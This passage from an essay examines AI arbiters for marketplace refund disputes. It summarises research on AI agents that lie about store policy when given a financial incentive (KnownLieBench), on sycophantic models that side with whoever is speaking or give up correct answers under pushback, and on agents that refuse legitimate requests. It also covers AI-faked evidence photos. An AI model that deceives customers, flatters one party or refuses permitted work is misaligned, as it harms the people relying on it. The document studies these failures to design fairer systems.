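The customer's initial trust barely changed how often the agents lied, but it made their lies more likely to work. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, the success rate rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. The customer was a model told how suspicious to be, so these rates don't estimate how people would behave. But they suggest a particular danger with arbiters, because a buyer has more reason to trust a supposedly neutral arbiter than a company's representative.

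An arbiter also has less need to lie. A customer-service agent has to persuade the buyer to accept store credit, whereas an arbiter can rule that the photographs do not prove the fungus was there at delivery. If the evidence is unclear, that ruling may contain no false statement. A model that does well on KnownLieBench has passed a useful test of honesty under pressure, but it could still resolve doubtful cases in the platform's favour.

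### Targets and training

KnownLieBench also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to imitate benchmark conversations that had ended with the customer receiving the correct remedy. Under the incentive, the model's lie rate fell from 51% of test conversations to 40%, a reduction of 11 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 18). The lie rate of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, also fell, but its test was too small to be conclusive.

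Training the small model towards the company's preferred outcome did not clearly increase lying, but this is only mildly reassuring. The training runs were short, and the researchers had far fewer examples of conversations that ended in the company's favour (10% of the original model's conversations) than in the customer's (49%). A platform with millions of past claims and a larger training budget might get a different result.

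*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. An arbiter doesn't need to negotiate, so a platform building one could readily accept that tradeoff.

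A platform can also introduce bias through the prompts it chooses, without training a model. Suppose a marketplace tries two prompts on 100,000 claims like the camera buyer's, each worth $400 and payable from its guarantee. One prompt leads the arbiter to refuse an additional 2% of the claims, which saves $800,000. The saving appears in the accounts, but any money wrongly withheld from buyers does not, because the marketplace does not know which refusals were wrong. A manager who keeps the cheaper prompt and repeats the comparison every month will gradually select for refusals, perhaps while believing that the arbiter is getting better at spotting bad claims. Choosing prompts to meet a customer retention target has a similar effect, but favours whichever party is more likely to leave.

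### An agent with one principal, an arbiter with none

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an "agentic loyalty problem", in which an AI agent serves the company that deploys it instead of the user. In its example, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the legal duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit.

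Loyalty to the user would solve the problem for a shopping agent, but an arbiter loyal to the camera buyer would wrong the seller. Disclosure, which Riedl and Desai also take from agency law, is more useful for arbitration. It means that people who deal with an agent should be able to find out whom it acts for. The parties to the camera dispute should know that the marketplace runs the arbiter and whether the marketplace would pay the refund itself.

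Li and Shi tested 13 models as agents that represent one person while talking to another. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers. In one example, the agent is selling a car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but has a private minimum of $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, then threatens to leave. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in or hints that the owner is eager to sell. An agent also fails if it turns down a legitimate request, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

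Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of trials. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, and the other three in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. The opponent was always another model, so skilled human negotiators might do more damage. Li and Shi attribute the failures of loyalty to a habit of helping whoever is speaking, which makes sense when a model has a single user but not when it represents someone who is absent.

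Researchers wrote a prompt with seven loyalty rules, which helped some models and left others no better or worse. The prompt also sometimes caused the agent to mistake its own principal for the opponent. In 12 cases designed to provoke this mistake, the agent wrongly refused its principal nine times. When the researchers labelled each message to show whether the agent was talking to its principal or a third party, the wrong refusals fell to three.

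An arbiter could have the same tendency to help the current speaker. If it talks to the buyer and the seller in separate chats, it might encourage each of them in turn, or give too much weight to whoever wrote last. Labelling every message as the claimant's or the respondent's is a simple precaution, though Li and Shi did not test it on arbiters.

Their scores are a poor guide to impartiality, however, because a good agent behaves in ways that would disqualify an arbiter. It keeps its principal's secrets, and the loyalty prompt tells it to treat the other side as an "adversarial stranger" and to regard that side's urgency and credentials as bargaining tactics. An arbiter should share relevant evidence with both sides and take a credential seriously if it bears on the case. If a marketplace turned its customer-service agent into an arbiter by changing a few lines of the prompt, any remaining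 loyalty rules could lead the agent to treat both buyer and seller as adversaries of the marketplace.

### Arbitrators who need to be chosen

Human arbitration offers a longer record of what happens when one side brings most of the business. The National Arbitration Forum was the largest American arbitrator of overdue credit card debts, according to ABA Journal's *An AG's Quick Victory*. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it, alleging that it presented itself as neutral while having extensive ties to the debt-collection industry, including a tie to a large collection agency through a hedge fund that part-owned the Forum. The National Consumers League complained in *NCL commends Minnesota attorney general for prosecution of arbitration firm* (2009) that the Forum marketed itself aggressively to card companies, mortgage lenders and debt buyers.

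Within a week, the Forum agreed to stop handling consumer arbitrations. *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reported that the Forum denied the allegations. The Forum continued to handle disputes over internet domain names. The settlement covered current and new consumer cases, according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General*. In the news report *State gets arbitrator to halt its work*, the head of the company that provided the Forum's administrative services blamed the exit on legal costs, the economy and uncertainty about future legislation.

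Because the case settled, no court decided whether the alleged ties had changed any award. The case is better evidence of how much a conflict of interest can damage a supposedly neutral body than of how biased that body's decisions were. Lord Cottenham's canal shares had raised the same kind of objection.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied awards in about 5,000 disputes between American consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator, FINRA, generates a random list of potential arbitrators, and each side can strike some names from it. The random list helped the researchers separate the effect of the parties' choices from differences between cases.

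Some arbitrators were consistently more generous to firms than others. An arbitrator one standard deviation more industry-friendly awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less in a case of median size. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. If both sides had known the arbitrators equally well, each would have struck the other's favourites, leaving those in the middle. Firms' advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the consumer hired a specialist lawyer.

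Firms' choices can also influence arbitrators who are not on a particular case. Arbitrators earn money only when selected. Consumers mostly cannot tell which arbitrators favour them, so mainly firms use arbitrators' records to decide whom to strike from the list. Each arbitrator therefore has a reason to be slightly friendlier to firms than the others. In the researchers' model, arbitrators who cared only about money would compete until all of them were as industry-friendly as possible. In the full version, arbitrators' own sense of fairness limits how far they go.

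Egan and colleagues estimated that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of the difference comes from firms' skill at striking names from the list of candidates, and 40% from a shift toward firms across the whole pool of arbitrators. Even a well-informed consumer cannot avoid the second effect, because it applies to every candidate. These estimates depend on the researchers' model of how arbitrators behave, since nobody has changed the selection system and observed the result.

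A marketplace choosing an AI arbiter has a greater advantage than a brokerage firm striking names. The marketplace alone selects the arbiter for every case, and it can compare the refund rates that different AI arbiters produce. The camera buyer probably can't see those rates. Companies selling AI arbiters to marketplaces would face much the same incentive as FINRA's arbitrators, but each contract would cover thousands of cases.

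### Past rulings and the platform's own rules

If developers trained an AI arbiter on rulings from a system biased toward the platform, the arbiter could learn that bias as normal practice. Testing it against other rulings from the same system would not expose the problem. If human staff wrongly refused 15% of valid camera claims because their managers watched refund costs, an AI that reproduced all their decisions would score 100% for agreement and wrongly refuse the same 15%. Comparing staff decisions with one another would not help much either if all the staff had adjusted to the same pressure.

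The American Arbitration Association's construction awards may be a safer source than consumer rulings, because construction disputes are often between two companies that may both know the arbitrators. Earlier research cited by Egan and colleagues found that competition for selection kept arbitrators balanced when both sides were well informed, as in disputes between unions and employers. That protection would be weaker in the consumer cases the association hopes to take on. The risk that AI arbiters would copy a bias is still inferred from human arbitration. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on sets of rulings with different biases, then give both the same new cases.

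The platform's rules can decide a case before the arbiter weighs any evidence. A marketplace could require buyers to report faults within three days, demand a written report from a repair shop, or define "not as described" to exclude defects inside a lens. An arbiter that applied such a rule honestly would reject the camera buyer's claim. It would also pass a swap test, because the rule applies equally to every buyer.

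KnownLieBench would not detect this either. Its cases in some areas, such as debt collection, rest on outside law, but eleven of its retail-refund clauses come from retailers' published policies. For those clauses, the benchmark measures whether an agent follows the retailer's policy truthfully, not whether the policy is fair.

### Making the arbiter independent

A platform can commit to a fixed set of written rules that both parties can read before the sale. This is a good defence against invented rules. In KnownLieBench, 82–96% of the lies analysed outside debt collection involved a false claim about policy, counting both the incentive condition and the one with instructions to deceive. If a ruling has to quote the clause it applies, ordinary software can check that the clause exists. Leaving this check to the parties is less reliable. The simulated customers could look up the policy at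 any time, but trusting customers detected only about a third of the lies told by the models that lied most under the incentive.

The platform should disclose the arbiter's prompt along with the rules, because a profit objective in the prompt could bias how the arbiter applies even a fair rule. If the platform fears that dishonest parties would exploit a public prompt, it could show the prompt to an independent auditor instead. But publishing a bad rule does not make it fair, since a buyer who knows about a three-day deadline still loses a claim filed on the fourth day.

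Another inexpensive remedy is not to tell the arbiter about the platform's financial exposure. The difference between KnownLieBench's control and incentive conditions suggests this can help a great deal with some models. The platform would have to remove general business objectives as well as figures, given So's result for "sound business judgment". The control's instruction to resolve the request accurately and according to policy is a better starting point. In the camera dispute, the arbiter needs to decide whether the camera matched its listing, and a separate payment system can work out who owes the $400.

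This remedy cannot undo what a model learned in training, and the people who revise its prompt may still see what refunds cost. A platform could put the arbiter under staff whose pay and targets do not depend on refund costs. They would be less likely to select prompts each month that lower those costs, though senior managers could still pressure them to do so.

Funding is harder to separate from outcomes. A marketplace could pay a fixed percentage of every sale into a refund fund and have no right to withdraw the money. Refusing the camera buyer a refund would then save the marketplace nothing directly, so c in the earlier formula would be zero. The marketplace would still care about losing the buyer's or the seller's future business. Over time, it could also lower the percentage if the fund had money left over, unless someone else set the rate.

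Paying arbiters more may not make them more independent. Egan and colleagues estimated that doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce the average consumer award by $45,000, because each selection would be worth more and arbitrators would compete harder to please firms. They suggest that weaker financial incentives, perhaps through a flat wage, could reduce this bias. This suggests funding an AI arbiter through a fixed budget over several years rather than a fee for each case from a platform that can switch suppliers at any time.

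When a platform hires an outside provider, the company that pays the refund no longer runs the arbiter. If the provider also writes the prompt, the platform no longer directly controls the instructions. But the provider still depends on the platform for business. The National Arbitration Forum was also an outside provider, and FINRA's arbitrators do not work for the brokerage firms whose cases they decide. If one provider's rulings cost a marketplace $800,000 a year more than a competing provider's would, the marketplace has a reason to switch and can do so without explaining why.

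Buyers on a marketplace do not choose the arbiter's provider and cannot compare its record with others, so the providers' argument that a reputation for bias would lose them business is not persuasive. The platform and its largest sellers are best placed to learn how an arbiter rules, while someone who buys one camera has little reason to investigate.

An outside provider would be more independent if the platform could not choose it or dismiss it over its rulings. A regulator, or a body representing both buyers and sellers, could approve several providers and assign each case to one at random. This resembles the arrangement that Egan and colleagues estimate would raise consumer awards by $60,000, although AI providers might respond differently from human arbitrators. The approving body would also have to review the platform's rules, since every provider would apply the same ones. An outside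 appeal could provide a further check.

Letting the parties choose between approved arbiters could make the bias worse than random assignment would, even though it sounds fairer. In Egan and colleagues' model, allowing each side to strike more names lowers awards to uninformed consumers, because firms make better use of the extra strikes. A shop with hundreds of past rulings would know which AI arbiter to avoid, while the camera buyer would have to guess.

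## Hearing both sides

Even a fully independent arbiter would get the camera dispute wrong if the seller's best photograph never reached it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the chance to be heard and to answer the other side as a cornerstone of a fair trial. The safeguards it lists include lawyers for both parties and a judge who manages the case fairly. The parties to a $400 marketplace dispute rarely have lawyers, so they depend more on how the platform designs the procedure.

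### Notice, disclosure and time to reply

The seller first has to learn what the buyer is claiming. A busy employee would probably send a template saying that a buyer has opened a case for an item "not as described". An LLM can write a notice for the particular case, in the seller's language, explaining that the buyer reports fungus inside the lens and wants the full $400 back, and that a photograph of the lens from before the sale would help. It can also answer questions about the procedure at any hour.

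The main risk is that the paraphrase changes the claim. If "fungus" becomes "dirt", the seller may reply that the lens only needs a wipe, and then lose on a point they never knew about. The platform should send the buyer's own words along with the plain version. The assistant that explains the notice should also not predict the result, because a seller who reads that the claim looks weak may not bother to search for the photograph.

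Each party also needs to see the other's evidence. Software can forward every file at once, hide home addresses and card numbers, and log when the recipient opened each item. An employee in a hurry might pass on only the photographs that seemed important, and a model that selects what to forward can make the same mistake. If the buyer wrote "I dropped the parcel but it looks fine" and the model filtered this out as small talk, the seller would lose a useful argument. It is safer to forward everything by default and visibly mark anything the platform has removed, so that the other party can object.

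An AI can rule within seconds, but the seller still needs time to find an old photograph or ask a repair shop how quickly lens fungus grows. A fair timetable is based on how quickly the parties can respond, and it gives a party more time when the opponent adds new evidence. An AI can apply one standard to every request for an extension, but it may also give in to whoever asks most insistently.

### The danger of private conversations

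When an arbiter chats with the buyer and later with the seller, each conversation contains only one account and one person to please. That makes chat a bad setting for a sycophantic model, even though it seems a friendly way to collect each story.

In the original *ELEPHANT* version of the paired-story test, Cheng and colleagues asked 11 models for one-word verdicts on 1,591 conflicts. They paired each story with a GPT-4o retelling from the viewpoint of the person at fault. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs, with rates from 15% to 68%.

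The table compares models from four developers in that study with the newer models that Klem and Peters tested in 2026. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators.

| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model, through the API | Newer model, in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 11.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 20.9% |
| Anthropic | 15% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 22.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 38.3% |
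| OpenAI | 22% (GPT-5) | 20.4% (ChatGPT-5.3) | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek | 65% (DeepSeek-V3) | 82.3% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 43.0% |

The newer models were not consistently better. These results reflect the models at the time of testing, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model during the study. Klem and Peters also put each pair to the consumer apps three times, in fresh conversations, and 91.4% of pairs got the same result every time. A platform that ran a one-sided chat three times and took the majority view would therefore mostly repeat the original error.

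Some of the measured sycophancy may come from omissions in the retold stories. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student audit by Wang from early 2026, found that 52% of the retellings had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. If a retelling omits the worst thing the narrator did, a model that clears the narrator may be judging the text correctly. This is a serious criticism of the benchmark, but platforms face the same problem because real parties also leave out details that hurt them. An arbiter that reads only one account can therefore reach the wrong decision without being sycophantic. Wang also found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which works through a problem before answering, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for V3.

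Rewording a first-person account as a third-person report made little difference to the verdicts when Cheng and colleagues tested it, and the prompt still lacked the other side's account. A platform might make this kind of change by rewriting "I received a camera with fungus" as "the buyer reports receiving a camera with fungus". GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell from 40% to 35% and Llama 3 8B's from 68% to 64%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%.

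A model can also give consistent verdicts while encouraging both parties in conversation. GPT-5 cleared both narrators in only 22% of pairs, but its longer replies accepted both narrators' framing of the conflict in 81%. An arbiter like this might advise a buyer on how to deal with a dishonest seller, then sympathise with the seller about a fussy buyer. Whichever of them lost would then have reason to feel betrayed by the ruling.

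An arbiter can still be warm. *FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy test, criticises the scores *ELEPHANT* gives to single replies for counting warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to minimise those scores passed by that measure, but most failed *FIGS*'s check for appropriate validation. The assistant that collects the buyer's statement can say that a faulty camera must be disappointing, but it should not say that the seller misled the buyer, because that is what the parties dispute.

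### Separate statements, one decision

A party who argues with the arbiter in a chat may also be able to talk it out of a correct view. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then paired each answer with a different one, including its reasoning, from another model. In one condition, the model received the rival answer as a user's reply. In the other, it saw both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. The models switched to the rival answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time side by side. Seven of the eight switched more often in conversation. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% of its correct answers in conversation and 43.4% side by side.

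Tone made an even larger difference. When a neutrally worded message asked the models to assess a rival answer but gave no reasons for it, they adopted it 24.1% of the time. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", they adopted it 84.5% of the time. Part of this may be obedience, since a model could read that sentence as an instruction. But a seller who disagrees with a provisional finding is quite likely to use similar wording, such as "The claim should be refused."

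The models also gave up more of their wrong answers in conversation, so it has some benefit. Kim and Khashabi therefore subtracted the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from the share of wrong answers that they replaced. The result was 24.6 points side by side and 21.1 in conversation, a modest advantage for judging both together. The models are now old, and a multiple-choice question has a definite answer, while the question of whether something "works perfectly" may not. Even so, there is little reason to give the last person to speak extra influence.

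A better design prevents either side from arguing with the arbiter alone. The buyer and the seller give their accounts separately, and each receives the other's account to answer. The arbiter then decides in a new session that contains both sides' statements and evidence, clearly labelled and in the same format, but not the chats in which the platform collected them. If the seller objects to a provisional finding, the platform adds the objection to the record, the buyer can answer it, and the arbiter decides in another new session.

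*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, uses a prompt of roughly this kind. It gives the model the facts and a summary of the legal issue, followed by one side's arguments and then the other's, and asks which party should prevail. In the camera dispute, the parties disagree about the facts, so the arbiter's prompt should give each side's version instead of a single statement at the top. One account still has to come first, and the order can affect the ruling.

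### Questions that draw out missing facts

Parties often don't know which facts matter. The buyer may not mention when they first noticed the fungus, and the seller may not think to say where the camera was kept for the previous year. A good arbiter would notice these gaps and ask about them. An AI has time to do this in every case, while an employee with a long queue may rule on whatever is in the file.

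Tests so far suggest that models make poor use of this advantage. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services, built from real exchanges between customers and companies on X. In each case, one model plays the company's agent and starts with the company's records and the customer's opening complaint. Another plays the customer, who knows the whole story but reveals it gradually, depending on how the agent responds.

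The agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had disclosed less than a fifth of the facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best models overall, made its first offer within two turns in 79% of conversations. On average, it had learned about a quarter of the facts by then. Agents scored better on how they treated the customer, how they ran the process and what remedy they reached when the researchers gave them the whole story at the start.

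Ng and colleagues also varied how the customer communicated. The agents often only reacted to passive customers, without moving the conversation forward, and they conceded too easily to very aggressive ones. An arbiter with both tendencies would learn too little from a quiet seller and concede too much to an angry buyer, even if it asked both the same opening question.

Written procedures raised GPT-5's average score on the benchmark's five-point scale from 3.45 to 3.92 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 3.50 to 3.90. Adding examples of past cases to the procedures removed much of the gain, perhaps because the models had trouble reconciling the two. Training also raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 2.95 to 3.58, and the trained model offered about half as much compensation.

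These agents represented a company and could spend its money to end an unpleasant conversation. An arbiter has no such budget, but it can take a similar shortcut by ruling before it asks questions. The benchmark used simulated customers and had no human agents for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a platform's staff would do better. Its results still support giving the arbiter a written list of facts to establish before it may rule. For the camera, the list could include when the buyer opened the parcel, when they first photographed the fungus, and whether the serial number in the photograph matches the listing.

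The wording of an arbiter's question can also be unfair. Asking a buyer "Did the seller assure you that the lens was clean?" suggests an answer that would help the buyer's case. Both parties should therefore see every question and answer, and have a chance to respond to anything new.

### Checking the summary and closing the record

Before the arbiter decides, each party should be able to correct the arbiter's summary of the case, as parties to the AI Arbitrator already can. An AI can summarise two long submissions in the same format within minutes and link every point to its source, but it can also omit a detail that matters. In Wang's audit, GPT-4o lost important details in about half the stories it retold from the opposite side. That task is harder than summarising, so the rate for summaries could be much lower.

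A party may approve a fluent summary without noticing what is missing. Asking "What important fact is not here?" would probably find more omissions than asking "Is this correct?" The buyer should also see the summary of the seller's case, because a mistake there could cost the buyer the refund. If a correction introduces a new fact, the other side needs a chance to answer it.

The platform then closes the record. Software can enforce this better than a person can, because it can freeze the files, note the time and reject anything that arrives later. But closing the record doesn't keep out information that comes from the arbiter itself. A model with web search might find a forum post saying that this lens is prone to fungus, or it might have learned something similar in training. Before relying on such information, the arbiter should put it to both parties. *Challenges for Generative AI in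 Legal Reasoning* observes that court proceedings follow no predetermined path and that a judge must be able to react to what happens. The platform likewise needs a way to reopen the record to both sides when an important question comes up late.

Filing software can also exclude a party by having no place for what they want to say. A respondent who makes a counterclaim, a claim of their own against the claimant, needs a chance to answer the claimant's defence to it. The American Arbitration Association added a step for this reply to its AI Arbitrator only in the January 2026 update. Claimants could already reply on their own claims, but respondents seem to have had no such step for about two months after the launch. At a hearing, the respondent's lawyer could have asked to speak. The gap may have harmed nobody, since the service had not yet issued any awards. Any platform could take the cheap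 precaution of adding a box for anything the forms do not cover and having a person read it.

### Unequal advocacy

Suppose the camera's seller is a large shop that sends a polished 900-word reply quoting every relevant clause. The buyer, writing in a second language, sends a photograph and the message "Lens have fungus. Not perfect." This contains most of what the claim needs, but the shop's reply gives the arbiter much more to agree with.

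In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, more reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even when it was wrong. Models abandoned 45.2% of their correct answers after reading a full argument, 34.3% after one with half the sentences removed, and 16.4% after a bare answer in neutral wording. The quality of the argument mattered too. In a sample scored by another model, successful rebuttals were on average slightly better than the original answers, while failed ones were worse. But the researchers also cite earlier findings that models prefer the longer of two responses of similar quality. A longer submission may deserve to win if it contains more evidence, but not if it only explains the same evidence at greater length.

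AI writing tools could narrow this gap if the buyer uses a free chatbot to match the shop's prose, or widen it if only the shop uses one. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* lists among its essential questions how to stop parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage. Banning these tools would take help away from people who write badly or in a foreign language, and the shop could still pay a lawyer. It seems better for the platform to offer both parties the same drafting tool and have each confirm every factual statement before sending it. Without that check, a buyer who told the tool "I saw fungus" might end up sending "I inspected the lens immediately upon delivery".

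The platform can also ask both parties the same questions, with the same word limit. Before weighing the case, the arbiter can turn each submission into a list of facts, evidence and arguments, which reduces the effect of writing style. The parties need to check these lists for the same reason they need to check the summaries.

It is harder to decide how far the arbiter should help the weaker party. The buyer may not know that the guarantee applies despite "sold as seen", and if the arbiter considered only the arguments it received, the shop would win that point by default. A reasonable approach is that the arbiter may apply the platform's rules even if neither party cites them, because they bind both, but must not supply facts for either side. If it notices a rule that neither party has discussed, it should ask both about it.

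A platform could measure how much advocacy affects an arbiter's rulings with the prompt from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, in which other models write the arguments for each party. A tester would keep the facts and one side's argument fixed, then replace the other side's argument with a shorter or clumsier version that makes the same points. If the rulings change often, they depend on how the arguments are written.

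### The silent party

The platform still has to decide a claim when the seller never replies. Refusing every unanswered claim would let sellers win by ignoring their messages, but granting every one would reward buyers who file claims against sellers unlikely to notice them. How much the platform can infer from a seller's silence depends on how reliably its notices arrive.

Suppose that 60% of sellers with no defence ignore a notice they have received, compared with 10% of sellers with a good defence. These figures are invented. Let f be the share of notices that never reach the seller. Silence is then more likely from a seller with no defence by a factor of

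L = [f + 0.6(1 − f)] / [f + 0.1(1 − f)].

If every notice arrives, L is 6, and silence is fairly strong evidence against the seller. If 5% go missing, L falls to about 4.3. If half go missing, L is about 1.5, and silence is very weak evidence. A platform that sends notices to an address the seller no longer uses should not treat silence as an admission.

Software can help by checking whether the seller opened the notice, sending a text message if the seller does not open the email, and writing in the language the seller uses on the site. A seller who opened the notice and listed six other items that afternoon has chosen not to answer, but one who has not logged in for a month may be in hospital. In the AI Arbitrator, a human can consider such differences, while a marketplace that rules automatically would have to write them into its procedure.

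If the seller has had proper notice and does not respond, the buyer should still have to prove the claim. The arbiter has only one account in a default case, and this is when models side most readily with the narrator. The arbiter should check separately whether the photograph shows fungus, whether it shows the right camera, and whether the guarantee covers the fault. A second model could list the questions a seller would probably have raised, as long as it does not invent a defence.

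A default ruling is fair if the notice reached the seller in words they could understand, they had a realistic time to answer, and the buyer's evidence supports the claim without relying on the seller's silence. The platform should also reopen the case if the seller soon shows a good reason for missing the deadline, which is easy to do while the platform still holds the $400.

### Feeling heard and being heard

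People may object to an AI arbiter because they think a machine cannot really listen. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this by giving short stories to a large sample of Americans. In one, a man called John buys a $2,500 camera online and finds a smudge on the lens. The shop refuses a refund, so he takes the dispute to arbitration and loses. Other participants read about a bail decision or a criminal sentence, which also went against John.

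Chen and colleagues varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decider reached the result. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Participants rated human proceedings as fairer overall, but a hearing raised the ratings of both human and algorithmic proceedings. They rated an algorithm that offered a hearing or a decision they could follow about as fair as a human who did not. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the preference for humans than did doubts about whether John had a voice or whether the decider understood him.

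This is encouraging for a platform that wants to offer AI hearings. However, the participants read about John and had no dispute of their own, and people who have just lost $400 may be less generous. The study also predates the chatbots most people now associate with AI, and experience with those could have changed opinions in either direction.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studied people who took part in a process themselves, though the process involved group decisions rather than disputes. Some gave interviews, some voted, and some did both. An interview could make a participant feel heard, but one interviewee who knew little about how the voting worked felt "between neutral and frustrated". Another participant said that feeling heard depended on whether the result went their way. Participants associated being heard with being able to express themselves and seeing how the process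 used what they had said.

A platform can make people feel heard without considering what they say. In Chen and colleagues' stories, John lost whether or not he had a hearing, yet the hearing still made the process seem fairer. A marketplace could similarly raise its satisfaction scores by adding a sympathetic chatbot whose transcripts never reach the arbiter. An arbiter can also consider every point in a seller's written reply but leave the seller feeling unheard by sending a two-line ruling that mentions none of them.

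Chen and colleagues quote the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who thought adjudication is distinctive because it lets a party present "proofs and reasoned arguments" for a decision in their favour. On that view, being heard means that the arguments can affect the result, and a platform can test this without surveying the parties. A tester adds one decisive item to the seller's reply, such as an independent inspection report from the day of posting that shows a clean lens, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. If the arbiter still grants the refund, and nothing else in the record explains why, the seller's evidence is not affecting the decision.

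## False evidence and attempts to steer the ruling

Letting both sides speak also gives each a chance to cheat. The camera buyer might lie about something only the buyer saw, such as the state of the lens when the parcel arrived. The buyer might also try to decide something the buyer has no authority to decide, for instance by writing in the claim that the guarantee adds $60 for repairs, so that the refund comes to $460. The platform needs independent evidence to catch the lie about the lens, but the arbiter can catch the invented $60 by checking the platform's own rules instead of relying on the buyer's account of them.

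### Refund fraud with generated photographs

A photograph used to be fair evidence of a fault, because faking one took some skill. An image generator can now add fungus to a picture of a clean lens in seconds. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) reports interviews with 29 people who deal with such fraud. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, including one who had worked for both. They described generated pictures of mouldy durians, cracked shoes and a phone case snapped in half. One merchant found that the same altered photograph had been used in claims against four shops.

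Chinese platforms are especially exposed to false evidence because many offer "refund-only" settlements, in which the buyer gets the money back and keeps the item. This makes sense for a rotten durian, but it often leaves the photograph as the only evidence. Software usually handles a claim first, based on the price, certain keywords and the buyer's account history. One platform worker said that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) are "basically directly approved", and the platform absorbs the loss. If the buyer rejects what the software offers, a human worker takes over. Expensive goods and accounts with unusually many refunds get closer scrutiny. Practice varies, and another worker thought refund-only claims should generally not be automated.

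When a picture looks suspicious, merchants and platform workers ask for a video or more angles, since AI-generated views of the same object are often inconsistent. They also search the web for earlier copies and check the file's metadata, which can record the device and the time. Some scan an anti-counterfeiting code on the product. Others rely on their knowledge of the goods, such as one merchant who rejected a claim about a detached zip because the zip was embedded in the garment and could not have fallen off a new one.

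Merchants who lose seldom appeal. Twelve of the 17 merchants said that collecting proof cost them far more than making a claim cost the buyer, and a fruit seller estimated the profit on an order at about one yuan. Eleven described paying or working to avoid bad reviews and platform penalties. They also expected to lose, because the rules favoured consumers and platforms rarely recovered money once a case was closed. A platform therefore can't assume that merchants who don't appeal accept its rulings.

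The researchers interviewed no buyers, and a merchant who suspects a fake may be looking at a real fault. The 29 interviews also can't show how common the fraud is. Merchants also described fraud that needs no AI, in which buyers ripped clothes or broke mirrors. Tests for generated images would not detect this fraud, because the photographs would show real damage.

### Two damage claims at Airbnb

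Sellers and hosts can submit false pictures too. The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) describes a London academic who rented a flat in Manhattan and left early. The host claimed more than £12,000 and sent photographs that included a cracked coffee table. Airbnb told her that "after careful review of the photos" she owed £5,314. She appealed, pointing out that the damage differed between two pictures of the same table, and offered a witness to the flat's condition when she left. Five days after the newspaper contacted Airbnb, the company told her it had accepted the appeal. She turned down smaller offers before getting back the full £4,269 cost of her booking.

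Nobody proved that the host had altered the photographs. Airbnb told him it could not verify them, which is a good reason to refuse a claim that rests on them. The company says a specialist team reviews damage claims, so the case does not show that human deciders are better than AI ones. A decider who took the guest's objection seriously could have compared the two pictures without forensic software.

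A later dispute in Hobart, Australia, depended on provenance checks, which try to establish where an image or document came from. mako's *המארח ב-Airbnb דרש כסף על סתימה באסלה* (2026), an Israeli news report, describes the Australian broadcaster ABC's findings. A host claimed A$1,755 from a French guest who had given him one star, and sent two invoices and a photograph of an overflowing toilet. Google's SynthID Detector, which looks for an invisible watermark left by Google's AI tools, showed that one of those tools had created or edited the photograph. Reddit users had reportedly found the watermark earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (2026).

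ABC also looked into the two companies named on the invoices. Neither matched an existing business, their registration numbers were invalid, and emails to them bounced. Airbnb rejected the claim and refunded the guest, but he had brought his flight home forward by ten days because he feared running out of money. Software could have checked the registration numbers before anyone asked him to pay, and that check works regardless of which tool made the picture.

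### What stricter proof costs

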